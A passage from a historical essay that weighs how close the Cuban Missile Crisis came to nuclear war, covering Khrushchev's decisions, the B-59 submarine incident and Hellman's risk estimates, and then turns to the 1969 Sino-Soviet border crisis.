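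The letter Khrushchev sent Kennedy the next day was much darker. He wrote that he had been through two wars, and that if another broke out "it would not be in our power to stop it" (Khrushchev, 1962, *Department of State Telegram Transmitting Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy*). He compared the crisis to a knotted rope. If both men kept pulling, the knot could become so tight that even the man who had tied it could not undo it, and they would have to cut it. Kennedy also feared a war that began through loss of control, but there is little sign of this fear in the Presidium notes from the day before. Khrushchev may have been more frightened than he let his colleagues see, or he may have thought Kennedy would be more likely to give the promise if he was frightened.

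Khrushchev's terms were vaguer than people often remember and did not plainly include removing the missiles. He offered to declare that Soviet ships were carrying no arms to Cuba. He wrote that if Kennedy promised not to invade or to support an invasion, "the necessity for the presence of our military specialists in Cuba would disappear".

### Raising the price

By the time the Presidium met on 27 October, Khrushchev was more confident. According to the notes in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, he said of the Americans that "they will not embark on an invasion", although this was impossible to guarantee. He thought they had meant to settle accounts with Cuba but had since reconsidered, and he did not expect them to attack at that moment. He then proposed asking them to give up their bases in Turkey and Pakistan as well, in which case "we will end up victorious". He dropped Pakistan from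 the letter, which Moscow radio broadcast at five that afternoon. He also told his colleagues not to be obstinate, so the demand was probably a bid rather than a condition for peace.

Khrushchev was confident partly because the Americans had not attacked. But a few quiet days were weak evidence. An invasion takes time to prepare, so the week would have looked much the same from Moscow whether Kennedy had given up the idea of attacking or was still getting ready. That same day, the Joint Chiefs were urging Kennedy to attack.

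Sergei Khrushchev links his father's demands even more closely to the danger. He writes that the draft letter of 26 October included the missiles in Turkey and Italy, and that his father removed them when Soviet intelligence reported that the Americans would invade within two days. The report was based on remarks by an American journalist, Warren Rogers. A Soviet diplomat then had lunch with Rogers, heard that the invasion had been postponed, and informed Moscow. On Saturday morning, annoyed at having been hasty, his father put Turkey back. But Sergei published this account forty years later, and the notes of 25 October mention only a trade of missiles for a pledge.

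The Presidium notes show Khrushchev asking for more on the day he sounded surest that the Americans would not invade. His confidence may have led to the demand, but if he had already decided to ask for more, he also had a reason to tell his colleagues that it was safe. On 25 October he had been just as sure that the Americans would not attack, yet he asked only for the pledge. So his demands followed his sense of danger only loosely until the morning after he asked for more.

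The demand about Turkey also makes it harder to believe that Khrushchev had sent the missiles only to protect Cuba. Castro drew that conclusion when he visited Moscow in 1963 and Khrushchev, by mistake, read him a passage about the exchange. The National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022) summarises the account Castro gave at a conference in 1992. He felt that an ally who was thinking of Cuba would have asked the Americans to leave their naval base on the island, end the embargo and stop the raids by Cuban exiles.

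### What changed overnight

On Sunday 28 October the Soviet leaders met at a government house outside Moscow. Malin's notes, in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, begin with Khrushchev saying that Soviet forces had orders to strike back if the Americans attacked, and that the Soviet Union agreed to dismantle the missiles. He then dictated a letter to Kennedy that did not mention Turkey.

Since the Presidium agreed on its demand the day before, Soviet officers in Cuba had shot down Major Anderson's U-2, and another U-2 had strayed into Soviet airspace. According to Sergei, his father later said that he understood the missiles had to go when Anderson was killed. If one general could fire an anti-aircraft missile without asking, another might launch a ballistic one. The surviving documents from the time show less alarm. Radchenko and Zubok found that Malinovsky reported the shootdown to Khrushchev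 as a necessary step to stop the Americans photographing Soviet bases, and gave no sign that it might have started a war. Two days after the withdrawal, Khrushchev told a visitor, with some satisfaction, that the Soviets had shot down a U-2 and that the flights had then stopped.

Radchenko and Zubok think a letter from Castro disturbed Khrushchev more. Castro wrote it during the night of 26 October, expecting an American attack within one to three days. He urged Khrushchev not to let the Americans use nuclear weapons first if they invaded to occupy the island. It is unclear when Khrushchev learned of the letter. In his son Sergei's account, an aide read out the main points at the Sunday meeting after Khrushchev had already argued for withdrawal, and the letter only removed his last doubts.

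According to Sergei, another alarm came during the meeting, when an intelligence report arrived that Kennedy would speak on television at five o'clock. A general said this meant Moscow time, and everyone assumed that Kennedy would announce an invasion. In fact, American television was going to repeat his speech of 22 October. Only Sergei tells this story in such detail, but other evidence also indicates that Khrushchev was in a hurry. He announced the withdrawal by radio, and in a cable published by the University of Maryland, Dobrynin reported that his own instructions reached Washington an hour and a half after the broadcast.

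Between Saturday and Sunday, the risk of spending another day bargaining over the American missiles in Turkey rose, while the benefit of removing them stayed the same. There were only fifteen, all obsolete, and another day of bargaining over them did not justify even a small chance of war. Khrushchev therefore did not need to think an invasion likely to decide that he could put off the issue.

### Did the Jupiter offer end the crisis?

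Robert Kennedy gave Dobrynin the secret promise about the Jupiter missiles on Saturday evening in Washington, when it was already Sunday in Moscow. Many accounts treat this as the deal that settled the crisis. The National Security Archive, for example, puts Khrushchev's decision only hours after the two men "agreed to swap" the missiles.

Malin's notes suggest a different order of events. They begin with the agreement to dismantle the missiles, followed by the dictation of the letter to Kennedy. Dobrynin's message appears only in the notes of a continued session, which a slightly different group attended. If Malin recorded events in the order they happened, Khrushchev decided to withdraw in return for the promise not to invade in Kennedy's official reply, and learned of the offer to remove the Jupiters afterwards.

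The agenda items in Malin's notes are numbered one, five, two and then three, so he does not seem to have copied a list prepared in advance. This makes it more likely that the notes follow the order of the discussion. But they are very short, and someone could have told Khrushchev about Dobrynin's report before the meeting reached it. In Sergei Khrushchev's account, an aide read the report aloud before his father made up his mind. Sergei also places the crucial approach about Turkey on 26 October, at an earlier meeting between Dobrynin and Robert Kennedy for which the evidence is thin. Where the two sources conflict, Malin's notes deserve more weight than Sergei's reconstruction because they were taken in the room. Even in Sergei's version, his father told the others to forget the Turkish missiles because Kennedy would remove them sooner or later.

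The Jupiter offer probably did not cause the withdrawal, though it made it easier to accept. Khrushchev cared about the offer once he had it. Radchenko and Zubok describe newly available cables to Dobrynin which suggest that Khrushchev wanted the Americans to use the word "agreement" so that he could present the outcome to his inner circle as a fair exchange. Without the offer, he might have resumed haggling over Turkey in November, while the missiles were still in Cuba.

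The same timing also makes it hard to argue that Robert Kennedy frightened Khrushchev into giving way. Dobrynin (1962), in *Dobrynin's Cable to the Soviet Foreign Ministry*, passed on a warning as well as an offer. Robert Kennedy had told him that the American military wanted to return fire and that the government would have to do so. If the cable came too late for the offer to matter, the warning came too late as well. But the threat of invasion had been plain for days. According to a review published by the National Security Archive, McNamara and Bundy argued in the 1980s that American conventional superiority in the Caribbean had settled the crisis. That fits Khrushchev's January 1963 letter to Castro, in which he explained that an American invasion would have defeated both the Cubans and the Soviet troops fighting beside them.

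Kennedy's promise may have reduced the danger much less than he hoped. That does not make it a mistake, since he could not read Malin's notes and was giving up very little.

### Khrushchev's account two days later

On 30 October Khrushchev explained himself to Antonín Novotný, the communist leader of Czechoslovakia. "This time we really were on the verge of war," he said, according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Minutes of Conversation between the Delegations of the CPCz and the CPSU* (1962), and he repeated the phrase later in the conversation. This is an early retrospective estimate, but he had good reason to make the danger sound great. China and Cuba were bound to call the withdrawal a surrender, and if war had been close, he could claim to have prevented it. He told Novotný that the world now saw the Soviet Union as the saviour of peace and that he himself looked like a lamb,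 which was "not bad either".

Khrushchev also made the evidence sound more alarming when he described it to Novotný. Castro had expected an attack in 24 to 72 hours, but Khrushchev said 24. Castro had proposed a nuclear strike if the Americans invaded to occupy Cuba, but Khrushchev left out the condition and said Castro wanted the Soviet Union to start an atomic war. His only comment on Turkey was that he had dropped the demand because the matter was too complicated to settle in time. The National Security Archive rightly says that this misled Novotný, since Khrushchev did not mention the secret promise. But if Malin's notes are in the right order, Khrushchev's explanation may fairly describe what he decided that Sunday morning.

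Khrushchev said in the conversation that an American attack would have meant nuclear war, and that "we could not be certain that they would not do so". He had similarly told the Presidium on 27 October that nobody could guarantee there would be no invasion, yet he had then increased his demands. His words are therefore little evidence of how far his estimate of the risk had moved. The withdrawal is better evidence that it had risen, because by 28 October he was no longer willing to spend even a day bargaining for something he had wanted the day before.

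### Castro's opposite conclusion

Castro was far more certain of an attack than Khrushchev was, and he did not want to concede anything. In his letter, which the Wilson Center's editors quote, he called an American attack "almost imminent". He wrote that an invasion would show American policy to be so dangerous that the Soviet Union must never give the Americans the chance to strike it first with nuclear weapons. That would be the time to remove the danger for good, "however harsh and terrible the solution would be". He later strenuously denied having proposed this.

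His reasoning is less mad than Khrushchev thought, if one accepts Castro's premise that the enemy would attack whatever happened. Under the break-even rule, a leader who believes this has no reason to make even a small concession. And if nuclear war is coming anyway, the only remaining question is who fires first. Castro was also thinking about Cuba, which the Americans might occupy within days. He had much less to lose from a wider war than Khrushchev did, although Khrushchev told Novotný that Cuba would be the first country to vanish from the face of the earth.

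Khrushchev rejected both of Castro's assumptions. He thought an agreement could still stop the Americans, and he did not believe that striking first would protect anyone. He told Novotný that the United States could always hit back because some of its missiles were hidden underground and others were on submarines, and that millions of Soviet citizens would die. In a note he dictated the same day, which Radchenko and Zubok quote, he asked whether the proposal was "a temporary madness or the absence of brains".

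Castro replied that an American promise was worthless. Khrushchev agreed that the imperialists could not be trusted, and added cheerfully that they could not trust him either, since his own foreign minister had lied to them about the missiles. But he said that one could not permit a war for that reason, because by Castro's logic a child born in a socialist country would have to attack the imperialists almost at birth.

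## How dangerous October 1962 was, on later evidence

Kennedy was long dead when Americans learned that Soviet troops in Cuba had tactical nuclear weapons, and Bundy had published his estimate of one in a hundred four years earlier. Their estimates also leave out a nuclear torpedo on a submarine that American destroyers were chasing on 27 October. Whether the leaders' odds were too high or too low depends partly on how much these dangers added to the risk. None of them could have caused a full nuclear exchange in one step, so the steps that would have had to follow matter as much as the near miss itself.

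### The tactical weapons in Cuba

Soviet troops had moved nuclear cruise missiles into position to destroy the American naval base at Guantánamo Bay if the Americans bombed or invaded Cuba, according to the historian Sheldon Stern's book review *The Silent Guns of Two Octobers* (History News Network, 2020). *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 55*, in The Nation, reports that McNamara worried in 1962 that a panicky Russian second lieutenant might fire a missile at the United States without orders. But he did not learn about the battlefield nuclear weapons in Cuba for another thirty years. He later said, in a remark Hellman quotes, that an American invasion would "almost surely" have met nuclear fire and required a nuclear response.

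The Presidium had barred General Pliev from firing nuclear weapons without Moscow's permission. But according to Cockburn's *Defensive, Not Aggressive* (2021), Serhii Plokhy's *Nuclear Folly* describes a dangerous delegation of launch authority. Commanders may not have followed written orders anyway. Khrushchev had told his forces to store the warheads miles from the missiles, but Stern writes that at least one base commander secretly moved them to his own site without asking Moscow. Troops about to lose a battle might have gone further and fired nuclear weapons without permission.

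These weapons could have led to a full exchange only if Kennedy had invaded. On 28 October the Joint Chiefs were still pressing for an air attack followed by an invasion, which they called "in the long run, the best course of action", and someone had drafted a speech in which Kennedy would announce that the air force had bombed the missile sites. Hellman adds that invasion preparations peaked on 15 November, more than two weeks after Khrushchev agreed to withdraw. But the draft speech shows only that Kennedy had kept the option open, and the evidence of 27 October suggests that he would probably have traded missiles before invading.

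The fighting would then have had to spread from Cuba to the two homelands. Prologue Magazine recounts that on 22 October Kennedy had made restraint harder by promising "a full retaliatory response" against the Soviet Union to any missile launched from Cuba. He was thinking of missiles aimed at American cities, but Stern doubts that Kennedy could have resisted the public demand for revenge if nuclear weapons had killed thousands of marines. The tactical weapons therefore made an invasion far more dangerous than the ExComm realised. They added much less to the danger of the blockade, because it gave Soviet troops in Cuba no landing force to fire at.

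### The torpedo on B-59

Each of the four Soviet submarines near Cuba carried a nuclear torpedo about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. On 27 October American destroyers found one of the submarines, B-59, near the quarantine line and dropped practice depth charges, each with roughly the force of a hand grenade, as a signal to surface. Washington had told Moscow about this signal two days earlier, but the journalist Michael Dobbs found that Moscow never passed the message to the submarines.

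The best-known account of what followed comes from Vadim Orlov, a communications officer on board. Sherwin draws on it in *The Cuban Missile Crisis Revisited* to describe a submarine with foul air, no radio contact with Moscow and a temperature of 45 degrees Celsius in its coolest compartment. In Orlov's account, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, shouted that war might already have started and ordered his men to arm the nuclear torpedo, saying, "We will die, but we will sink them all." Vasily Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade, happened to be on board and talked him out of it.

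Arkhipov told the story differently in his only known public account, which he gave at a conference in 1997 and the National Security Archive (2022) published in translation. He placed the dangerous moment after B-59 had surfaced that night to recharge its batteries. American planes flew 20 to 30 metres above the conning tower, shone searchlights and fired more than 300 shells, and the noise and light left Savitsky unable to understand what was happening. Arkhipov said that Savitsky could have ordered an emergency dive without thinking, and that nobody would then have asked whether the plane was shooting at the submarine or past it. He did not say that Savitsky had ordered anyone to ready the nuclear torpedo.

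Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines, described the incident in a 2012 interview. He said that Savitsky had called for a dive and for the nuclear torpedo, but that a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway down from the conning tower. Arkhipov, still at the top, saw that the Americans were signalling, called Savitsky back and calmed him. In Ketov's account, the order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

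None of these witnesses is ideal. Arkhipov was on the conning tower, but he was angry that the story had come out and thought it was part of a plot to defame the Soviet navy. Orlov was elsewhere in the submarine, and Ketov was not aboard it. Savitsky had died before the conference, and the report the commanders drafted in December 1962 did not mention the incident. Two other B-59 officers also said that Savitsky had called for the torpedo, so he probably did, but it is much less certain how close the crew came to firing it.

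Hellman thinks a probability of about 25 per cent "would not be unreasonable", since one of the two officers involved wanted to use the weapon. One disagreement between two men is weak evidence for any specific probability. On Ketov's account, 25 per cent looks too high, because the order still had to reach the torpedo officer and the crew had to load and fire before anyone calmed the captain down. American ships forced two other nuclear-armed submarines to surface without Arkhipov aboard, and neither fired. This is only modest evidence of restraint, because they surfaced after Khrushchev had announced the withdrawal.

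Sherwin thinks that if B-59 had fired its nuclear torpedo, it could have sunk several ships and that this was "guaranteed to trigger a nuclear response". But Kennedy's public promise to retaliate covered missiles from Cuba, not torpedoes, and the attack would have been at sea, away from any city. He would have been under terrible pressure to retaliate, but he could have hit a naval target or demanded an explanation first. Hellman says that the B-59 incident by itself justifies putting the risk of full-scale nuclear war above 10 per cent. If the chance of firing was 25 per cent, his figure requires a more than 40 per cent chance that a nuclear explosion at sea would have led to full-scale nuclear war. If the chance of firing was only 5 per cent, the incident cannot justify his figure even if escalation was certain.

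### The U-2 over Siberia

On the same day, Captain Chuck Maultsby was flying a U-2 from Alaska, officially to sample the air for signs of Soviet nuclear tests. He lost his way over the Arctic and entered Soviet airspace. Soviet MiGs took off to intercept him, as did American F-102 fighters to bring him home. Because of the alert, the only air-to-air missiles the F-102s carried had nuclear warheads. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whom Hellman quotes, wrote that the only remaining control over those weapons was "the discipline of the individual pilots".

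The MiGs never reached Maultsby or his escorts. They could climb only to about 60,000 feet, and the U-2 flew at 70,000. Even if the fighters had met, nuclear war would have required an American pilot to fire a nuclear missile and Moscow to treat an explosion in the air over a remote region as the start of a war. Soviet commanders might also have mistaken the U-2 for a last reconnaissance flight before an American attack, but they seem to have done nothing more than send up fighters.

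Stern wonders in History News Network whether Maultsby's flight was part of an abandoned plan for a first strike. He notes that within hours Rusk was reading Kennedy what sounded like a prepared cover story, and that the official report is still classified. This is weak evidence, since an official can write a cover story in an hour or two. Unless the classified report shows otherwise, the flight probably added less to the risk than B-59 did.

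### Hellman's estimates

In 2022, Hellman put the chance that a crisis like that of 1962 would lead to full-scale nuclear war at more than 10 per cent. This was his judgment after studying the near misses, not the result of a calculation. He imagined ten such crises and judged that humanity "would not have much chance" of surviving them all. The chance of surviving all ten is about 35 per cent if each carries a 10 per cent risk of war, and 11 per cent if each carries a 20 per cent risk, which fits his wording better.

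Hellman also estimates the chance of a full-scale nuclear war in an average year, by ruling out numbers that seem too high or too low. Hellman (2020), in *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA*, rejects 10 per cent a year as too high because the chance of getting through sixty years would then have been less than one in 500. He thinks 0.1 per cent is too optimistic because it would mean that present policies could continue for about a thousand years before a war, and in that time there would be about fifteen crises as bad as Cuba if they kept coming at the rate of one every 66 years. That leaves about 1 per cent, by which he means anything from 0.3 to 3 per cent. The estimate is for the years before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, after which he thought the risk was much higher.

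Hellman's estimates of a 10 per cent chance of war in the Cuban crisis and a 1 per cent risk in an average year are harder to reconcile than they seem. One such crisis every 66 years would add only about 0.15 per cent a year. For crises like Cuba alone to produce a risk of 1 per cent a year, each would need about a two in three chance of ending in full-scale nuclear war. Hellman can reply that most of the danger lay elsewhere, and he thinks the worst month of 1962 may have held little more than a tenth of all the risk since 1955. But the 1 per cent figure then depends mainly on lesser crises and false alarms, none of which he considers as dangerous as Cuba. His estimate for October 1962 could therefore be right even if his estimate for the average year is several times too high.

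### How much was luck?

McNamara came to believe that the world had been lucky to avoid nuclear war for so long. For him, the main lesson of the crisis was that "the indefinite combination of human fallibility and nuclear weapons will destroy nations". Sherwin, who was a junior officer in an American anti-submarine squadron in 1962, calls luck the "indispensable ingredient" in the peaceful outcome. He thinks the world avoided nuclear war because Arkhipov happened to be on that submarine.

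That claim assumes both that Savitsky would have fired without Arkhipov and that a nuclear war would have followed. But Ketov's version gives chance an even larger role in one respect, because the outcome depended on a blocked stairway as well as a calm officer. Hellman also sees luck in the failure of the Bay of Pigs invasion the year before. Without that failure, he argues, Kennedy might have trusted his generals more when they urged him to attack Cuba. *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, a survey of the scholarship, finds that recent histories tend to treat the outcome as "a lucky draw and a near-catastrophe".

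### The case that both leaders would have stopped

Voorhees, a Washington lawyer, rejects this view in *The Silent Guns of Two Octobers*. He argues that neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev intended to start a nuclear war and that much of their rhetoric was posturing. He begins with Checkpoint Charlie in 1961, where the two men arranged for their tanks to withdraw before anyone was hurt. He thinks they settled the missile crisis so quickly because each could end it on his own authority and neither thought the dispute was worth even a conventional battle. When Soviet officers shot down Major Anderson's U-2, Khrushchev was furious with them and Kennedy did not retaliate. Voorhees sees both reactions as proof that the two leaders were determined to avoid war, and he concludes that fear of nuclear weapons "virtually guaranteed" a quick settlement.

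He is largely right about the leaders. Stern, who has listened to hundreds of hours of Kennedy's tapes, agrees that Kennedy would never have chosen nuclear war. Dobbs said on New Hampshire Public Radio's *On The Brink* (2008) that by the end Kennedy and Khrushchev were "pretty much on the same side", both trying to get out of a crisis they had helped create.

But a leader who wants to avoid war can prevent only what he hears about in time. The Soviet embassy in Washington sent its coded messages to Moscow by commercial telegram. A bicycle courier collected them, and they then took 8 to 12 hours to arrive. Voorhees accepts that subordinates might have "pull[ed] the trigger", but he thinks tight control by the leaders made this much less likely. He assumes that Savitsky, the captain of B-59, could tell signals from real depth charges, although Dobbs found that nobody on the submarine knew about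 the signalling procedure. Savitsky could therefore have mistaken the signals for an attack, so "virtually guaranteed" is too strong.

Voorhees's argument is more persuasive about what would have happened after a first nuclear explosion. Kennedy and Khrushchev were desperate to avoid war on Saturday morning. They would still have been desperate to avoid it after the loss of a destroyer that evening, and both would have had strong reasons to stop. This lowers the chance that they would have gone on to destroy each other's countries, though not the chance that Savitsky would have fired.

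The political scientist John Mueller doubts the danger of nuclear war more generally. His *Nuclear Weapons Don't Matter* (2018) lists failed predictions of disaster, including the novelist C. P. Snow's claim in 1960 that several nuclear weapons would certainly go off within ten years. "Either we are the luckiest people in history or the risks have been overstated," Mueller writes. In *Korea, Massive Extrapolation, Deterrence, and the Crisis Circus* (2021), he argues that neither side in the Cuban crisis meant to start a nuclear exchange, that the leaders kept the crisis from escalating, and that the missiles would have sat unused if they had stayed in Cuba.

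The failed predictions are good evidence against people who were sure that war was coming, but poor evidence against Hellman. At his 1 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding nuclear war for the 66 years from 1955 was about 52 per cent, so avoiding it did not require extraordinary luck. Mueller's point about intentions is open to the same objection as Voorhees's, since Savitsky was not carrying out either leader's intentions. Even Gavin (2020), in *How Dangerous?*, an essay on nuclear alarmism, makes an exception for Cuba as arguably the last real threat of thermonuclear war.

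### What one peaceful ending proves

The fact that the crisis of October 1962 ended without nuclear war only slightly supports the view that the risk was low. A peaceful ending was 99 per cent likely if the chance of nuclear war was 1 per cent, and still 90 per cent likely if it was 10 per cent. Someone who initially thought these two estimates equally plausible should therefore, after learning that no war occurred, give the lower one a probability of 52 per cent and the higher one 48 per cent.

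A larger number of crises would give better evidence of the risk in each. The chance that ten crises all end without war is about 90 per cent if each carries a 1 per cent risk, and about 35 per cent if each carries a 10 per cent risk. Someone who began by thinking the two estimates equally likely should, after ten peaceful endings, give the lower one a probability of 72 per cent. It would take more than thirty peaceful endings to favour it by twenty to one. The calculation assumes that the crises are equally dangerous and that leaders learn nothing from one to the next, and there have not been ten crises like Cuba.

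Hellman tries to learn more from each crisis by looking at how close it came to war. He compares nuclear deterrence to the Concorde, the supersonic airliner, which had no fatal crash until July 2000. In that crash, a tyre burst, the debris pierced a fuel tank and the fuel caught fire. But Concordes had burst tyres long before then, at 10 to 100 times the rate of slower airliners, and more than a tenth of those bursts had pierced a tank. Hellman argues that anyone who had studied these partial failures could have seen the danger before the crash.

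Studying near misses is a sensible way to learn about rare disasters, but it works better for aeroplanes than for nuclear crises. Engineers could count burst tyres and damaged tanks, while historians have a single incident aboard the submarine B-59 and disagree about what happened. A near miss can also show that the safeguards worked. Arkhipov's presence may have been luck, or he may have been the kind of officer whom navies put on board partly to restrain a frightened captain.

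### Can anyone know the odds?

One objection to these estimates is that the odds are unknowable. October 1962 happened only once, and no nation has used nuclear weapons in a war between nuclear powers, so there is no frequency to measure. The estimates for each step are opinions, so multiplying them produces another opinion. In a joint article with Hellman, the computer scientist Vinton Cerf preferred to describe the danger qualitatively, and Hellman agrees that most people find this easier to relate to.

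Hellman replies that a very rough number can be enough. People could reasonably accept a yearly risk of nuclear war of one in 100 million, about the same as the risk of an asteroid causing human extinction, but not a risk of 1 per cent. These numbers differ by a factor of a million, so an estimate that is wrong by a factor of ten can still show whether the risk is acceptable. Hellman also reports informally asking about a thousand people, most of whom agreed that 10 per cent a year was too high an estimate and 0.1 per cent too low. Their agreement adds little, since they had no more data than he did.

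His reply works for deciding whether the risk was worth worrying about, but less well for deciding between Bundy and Hellman on October 1962, because their estimates of 1 per cent and 10 per cent are only a factor of ten apart. The table shows how two readers of the same evidence could end up on opposite sides. Its figures are invented, except for Hellman's 25 per cent for the torpedo.

| Route to a full exchange | Cautious reader | Alarmed reader |
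|---|---|---|
| Kennedy invades Cuba | 5% | 20% |
| Soviet troops then use a nuclear weapon | 50% | 75% |
| A full exchange follows | 20% | 40% |
| **Risk from an invasion** | **0.5%** | **6%** |
| B-59 fires its nuclear torpedo | 2% | 25% |
| A full exchange follows | 20% | 40% |
| **Risk from B-59** | **0.4%** | **10%** |
| An F-102 fires a nuclear missile | 0.1% | 2% |
| A full exchange follows | 10% | 25% |
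| **Risk from the stray U-2** | **0.01%** | **0.5%** |

The cautious reader's total is about 0.9 per cent, close to Bundy's estimate, and the alarmed reader's is about 16 per cent, which fits Hellman's. Neither set of figures is absurd. The two readers disagree most about whether Savitsky would have fired. Better Russian records might one day help settle that question, but no record can show what Kennedy and Khrushchev would have done after a first nuclear explosion.

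A total risk of nuclear war far below 1 per cent is hard to defend, because it requires confidence that Kennedy would not have invaded, that B-59 would not have fired, and that the leaders could have stopped a nuclear war once it had begun. So Dillon was probably wrong to say there was no real risk. Bundy put the risk at no more than 1 per cent, which is near the low end of what the later evidence allows.

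## 1969: Mao's fear of a Soviet nuclear attack and Nixon's secret alert

In October 1969 the Chinese leader, Mao Zedong, left Beijing because he feared a Soviet nuclear attack, which never came. The same month President Nixon secretly put American nuclear forces on alert, hoping to worry the Soviet Union into helping him end the Vietnam War.

### The fighting on the Ussuri

China and the Soviet Union had once been allies, but by 1969 both had massed troops along their border. One of the places they disputed was Zhenbao, a tiny uninhabited island in the Ussuri River. *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict* (Gerson, 2010) describes how about 300 Chinese soldiers hid there on the night of 1 March. The next morning a smaller party marched openly across the ice, drew out the Soviet border guards and opened fire. More than 31 Soviet guards died, according to *Restoring Chaos to History* (Lüthi, 2012).

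Gerson thinks Mao attacked to prevent a war. Soviet troops had invaded Czechoslovakia the previous August, and Moscow had claimed the right to intervene in other communist countries. Mao hoped that a short, sharp attack would show that China could not be bullied. Gerson found little sign that Soviet nuclear weapons influenced the decision. If Gerson is right, Mao neglected the chance of a nuclear response when he attacked a country that could have destroyed China.

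On 15 March the Soviets fought back on Zhenbao with at least 50 tanks and armoured carriers and about 10,000 artillery rounds. Mao reportedly told his army to stop fighting. Soviet radio stations began broadcasting in Mandarin about rockets that could carry nuclear warheads almost anywhere, and about the "utter defeat" awaiting Mao. When Western newspapers called this a nuclear threat, Moscow denied it. On 21 March the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, tried to telephone Mao, but the Chinese operator called him a "revisionist element" and hung up.

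### From "empty show of strength" to evacuation

No Chinese leader is known to have put a number on the chance of a Soviet attack. In April the prime minister, Zhou Enlai, called the Soviet threats "an empty show of strength". In July four veteran marshals, whom Mao had asked to study the international situation, reported that a major Soviet war was "unlikely" in the foreseeable future. They thought talk of a nuclear attack was mostly an empty threat.

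Mao agreed with them until August. On 13 August Soviet troops ambushed and killed 38 Chinese soldiers near the border with Kazakhstan, in an area that Beijing thought especially hard to defend. Five days later a Soviet diplomat, Boris Davydov, asked a State Department official over lunch what the United States would do if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear installations. On 27 August Richard Helms, the director of the CIA, told the press that Moscow had been asking communist governments in Eastern Europe similar questions. China immediately ordered preparations to evacuate its cities, move industry out of them and dig shelters.

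American officials doubted an attack was coming. On 10 September William Rogers, the secretary of state, told Nixon that the odds of a Soviet strike on China's nuclear sites were "substantially less than fifty-fifty", which could mean anything from 1 to perhaps 35 per cent. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, took the danger more seriously because he thought the Soviets "would not ask such questions lightly". Both men were judging the chance of an attack on a few sites, perhaps with conventional bombs, not the chance of a full nuclear exchange.

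Kosygin met Zhou at Beijing airport on 11 September. Some Chinese leaders feared that the plane would be full of Soviet commandos, and Mao put troops around the airport on alert. Zhou asked about the rumours of a strike and warned that China would treat an attack as war and fight to the end. Kosygin said that Moscow had no interest in war. When Chinese leaders reread the minutes, they noticed that he had not specifically ruled out using nuclear weapons. On 16 September Victor Louis, a Soviet journalist close to the KGB, wrote in a London newspaper that the world would learn of an attack on China's nuclear test site only after it had happened. Mao and Zhou began to compare Kosygin's visit to Japanese diplomacy before Pearl Harbor.

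The four marshals were calmer. Their report of 17 September acknowledged that the Soviets "might attack", but argued that Moscow lacked the will for a war with China. When Kosygin's next letter proposed border talks but did not mention nuclear weapons, Mao and Zhou, according to Lüthi, took the omission to mean that war was imminent. They also believed, wrongly, that Washington was backing Moscow and would join the war late, on the winning side. Nixon had told his National Security Council in August that he would not "gang up" on China, but nobody had said so in public.

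Lin Biao, the defence minister and Mao's chosen successor, expected an attack on 1 October, China's national day. He put the army on full alert and proposed draining a reservoir near Beijing in case the Soviets bombed the dam, but Zhou pointed out that this would flood the communities below it. No attack came. Gerson writes that Chinese leaders took this as proof that an attack was still coming, and now expected it on 20 October, when the border talks were due to open.

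By early October Chinese leaders had been wrong about both the airport meeting and the national day, and they should have become less worried. Suppose a leader thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that Moscow has planned an attack, and a 50 per cent chance that a planned attack would come on the date he expects. If that date passes quietly, he should lower his estimate of the chance that an attack is planned to 33 per cent. After a second quiet date, he should lower it to 20 per cent.

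Mao did not want the whole leadership in one city because, he said, "one atom bomb would kill many". He went to Wuhan, Lin flew to Suzhou, and military commanders moved into a bunker in the hills west of Beijing. On 18 October, without asking Mao first, Lin ordered the Chinese missile forces to prepare for launch, though he insisted that only Mao could approve firing. The order included a type of missile that was not yet operational. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Sino Soviet Border Dispute Fact Sheet* (2023) calls this the only time China has put its nuclear forces on full alert. Lin refused to sleep until the plane carrying the Soviet negotiators had landed safely.

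### What Moscow intended

Much less is known about Soviet plans than about Chinese fears. Arkady Shevchenko, a senior Soviet official who later defected, recalled that the defence minister, Andrei Grechko, wanted to use huge nuclear weapons to remove the Chinese threat "once and for all". By Shevchenko's account, another senior officer, Nikolai Ogarkov, replied that a massive attack would mean world war and that a few bombs would not defeat a country of China's size.

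Gerson found no evidence that Moscow seriously considered a nuclear strike, and he thinks the threats were meant to force China to negotiate. Lüthi says Soviet leaders were undecided for a time, then dismissed nuclear war against such a populous country as unfeasible. The two accounts differ over how deliberate the threats were, but both suggest that the chance of a nuclear attack was small by October. However, the relevant Soviet archives are still largely closed, so the lack of evidence should not reassure us much.

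China's threat of a ground war may have helped to keep the chance of nuclear war small. The CIA estimated that China had fewer than ten medium-range missiles and a handful of bombers, all vulnerable to a surprise attack, and Mao had said that China could not be counted as a nuclear country. Beijing therefore threatened an endless ground war. Shevchenko wrote that the Politburo, as the Presidium was now called again, was terrified of an invasion by millions of Chinese. A strike on China's nuclear sites would have made that invasion more likely.

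### Did fear bring China to the talks?

Gerson calls 1969 a rare case in which nuclear threats forced a country to negotiate. China had put off the Soviet proposals of March and April. In May it replied with the condition that Moscow recognize the existing border treaties as unequal, which it must have known Moscow would reject. In September, two weeks after Helms spoke to the press, China agreed to meet Kosygin.

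Lüthi writes that Beijing agreed to see Kosygin for a different reason, "to whet the appetite of the Americans", after the Romanian prime minister told Zhou on 7 September that Nixon wanted better relations with China. Lüthi adds that Mao and Zhou later hoped border talks would give them more leverage over Washington. In March, before he feared a nuclear attack, Mao had also ordered preparations for negotiations, so he did not need a nuclear threat to see the value of talks.

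The two explanations are compatible, since China had more reason to want American friendship if it feared a Soviet attack. Zhou raised the rumoured strike at the start of the airport meeting, which is hard to explain if he was thinking only of Washington. Fear probably ended the delay, but it also made the talks look like a trap, and Zhou asked to postpone them by ten days, perhaps to gain time to prepare for war. In *The 1969 Nuclear Crisis*, Logan and Torigian (2024) re-examine the crisis using hundreds of newly available sources and also emphasise confusion and contingency.

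Agreeing to talk was a small concession, since China did not have to give up any territory to begin the negotiations, which lasted for decades. Under the break-even rule, even a slight chance of a nuclear attack would have justified that concession.

### Nixon's "madman" idea

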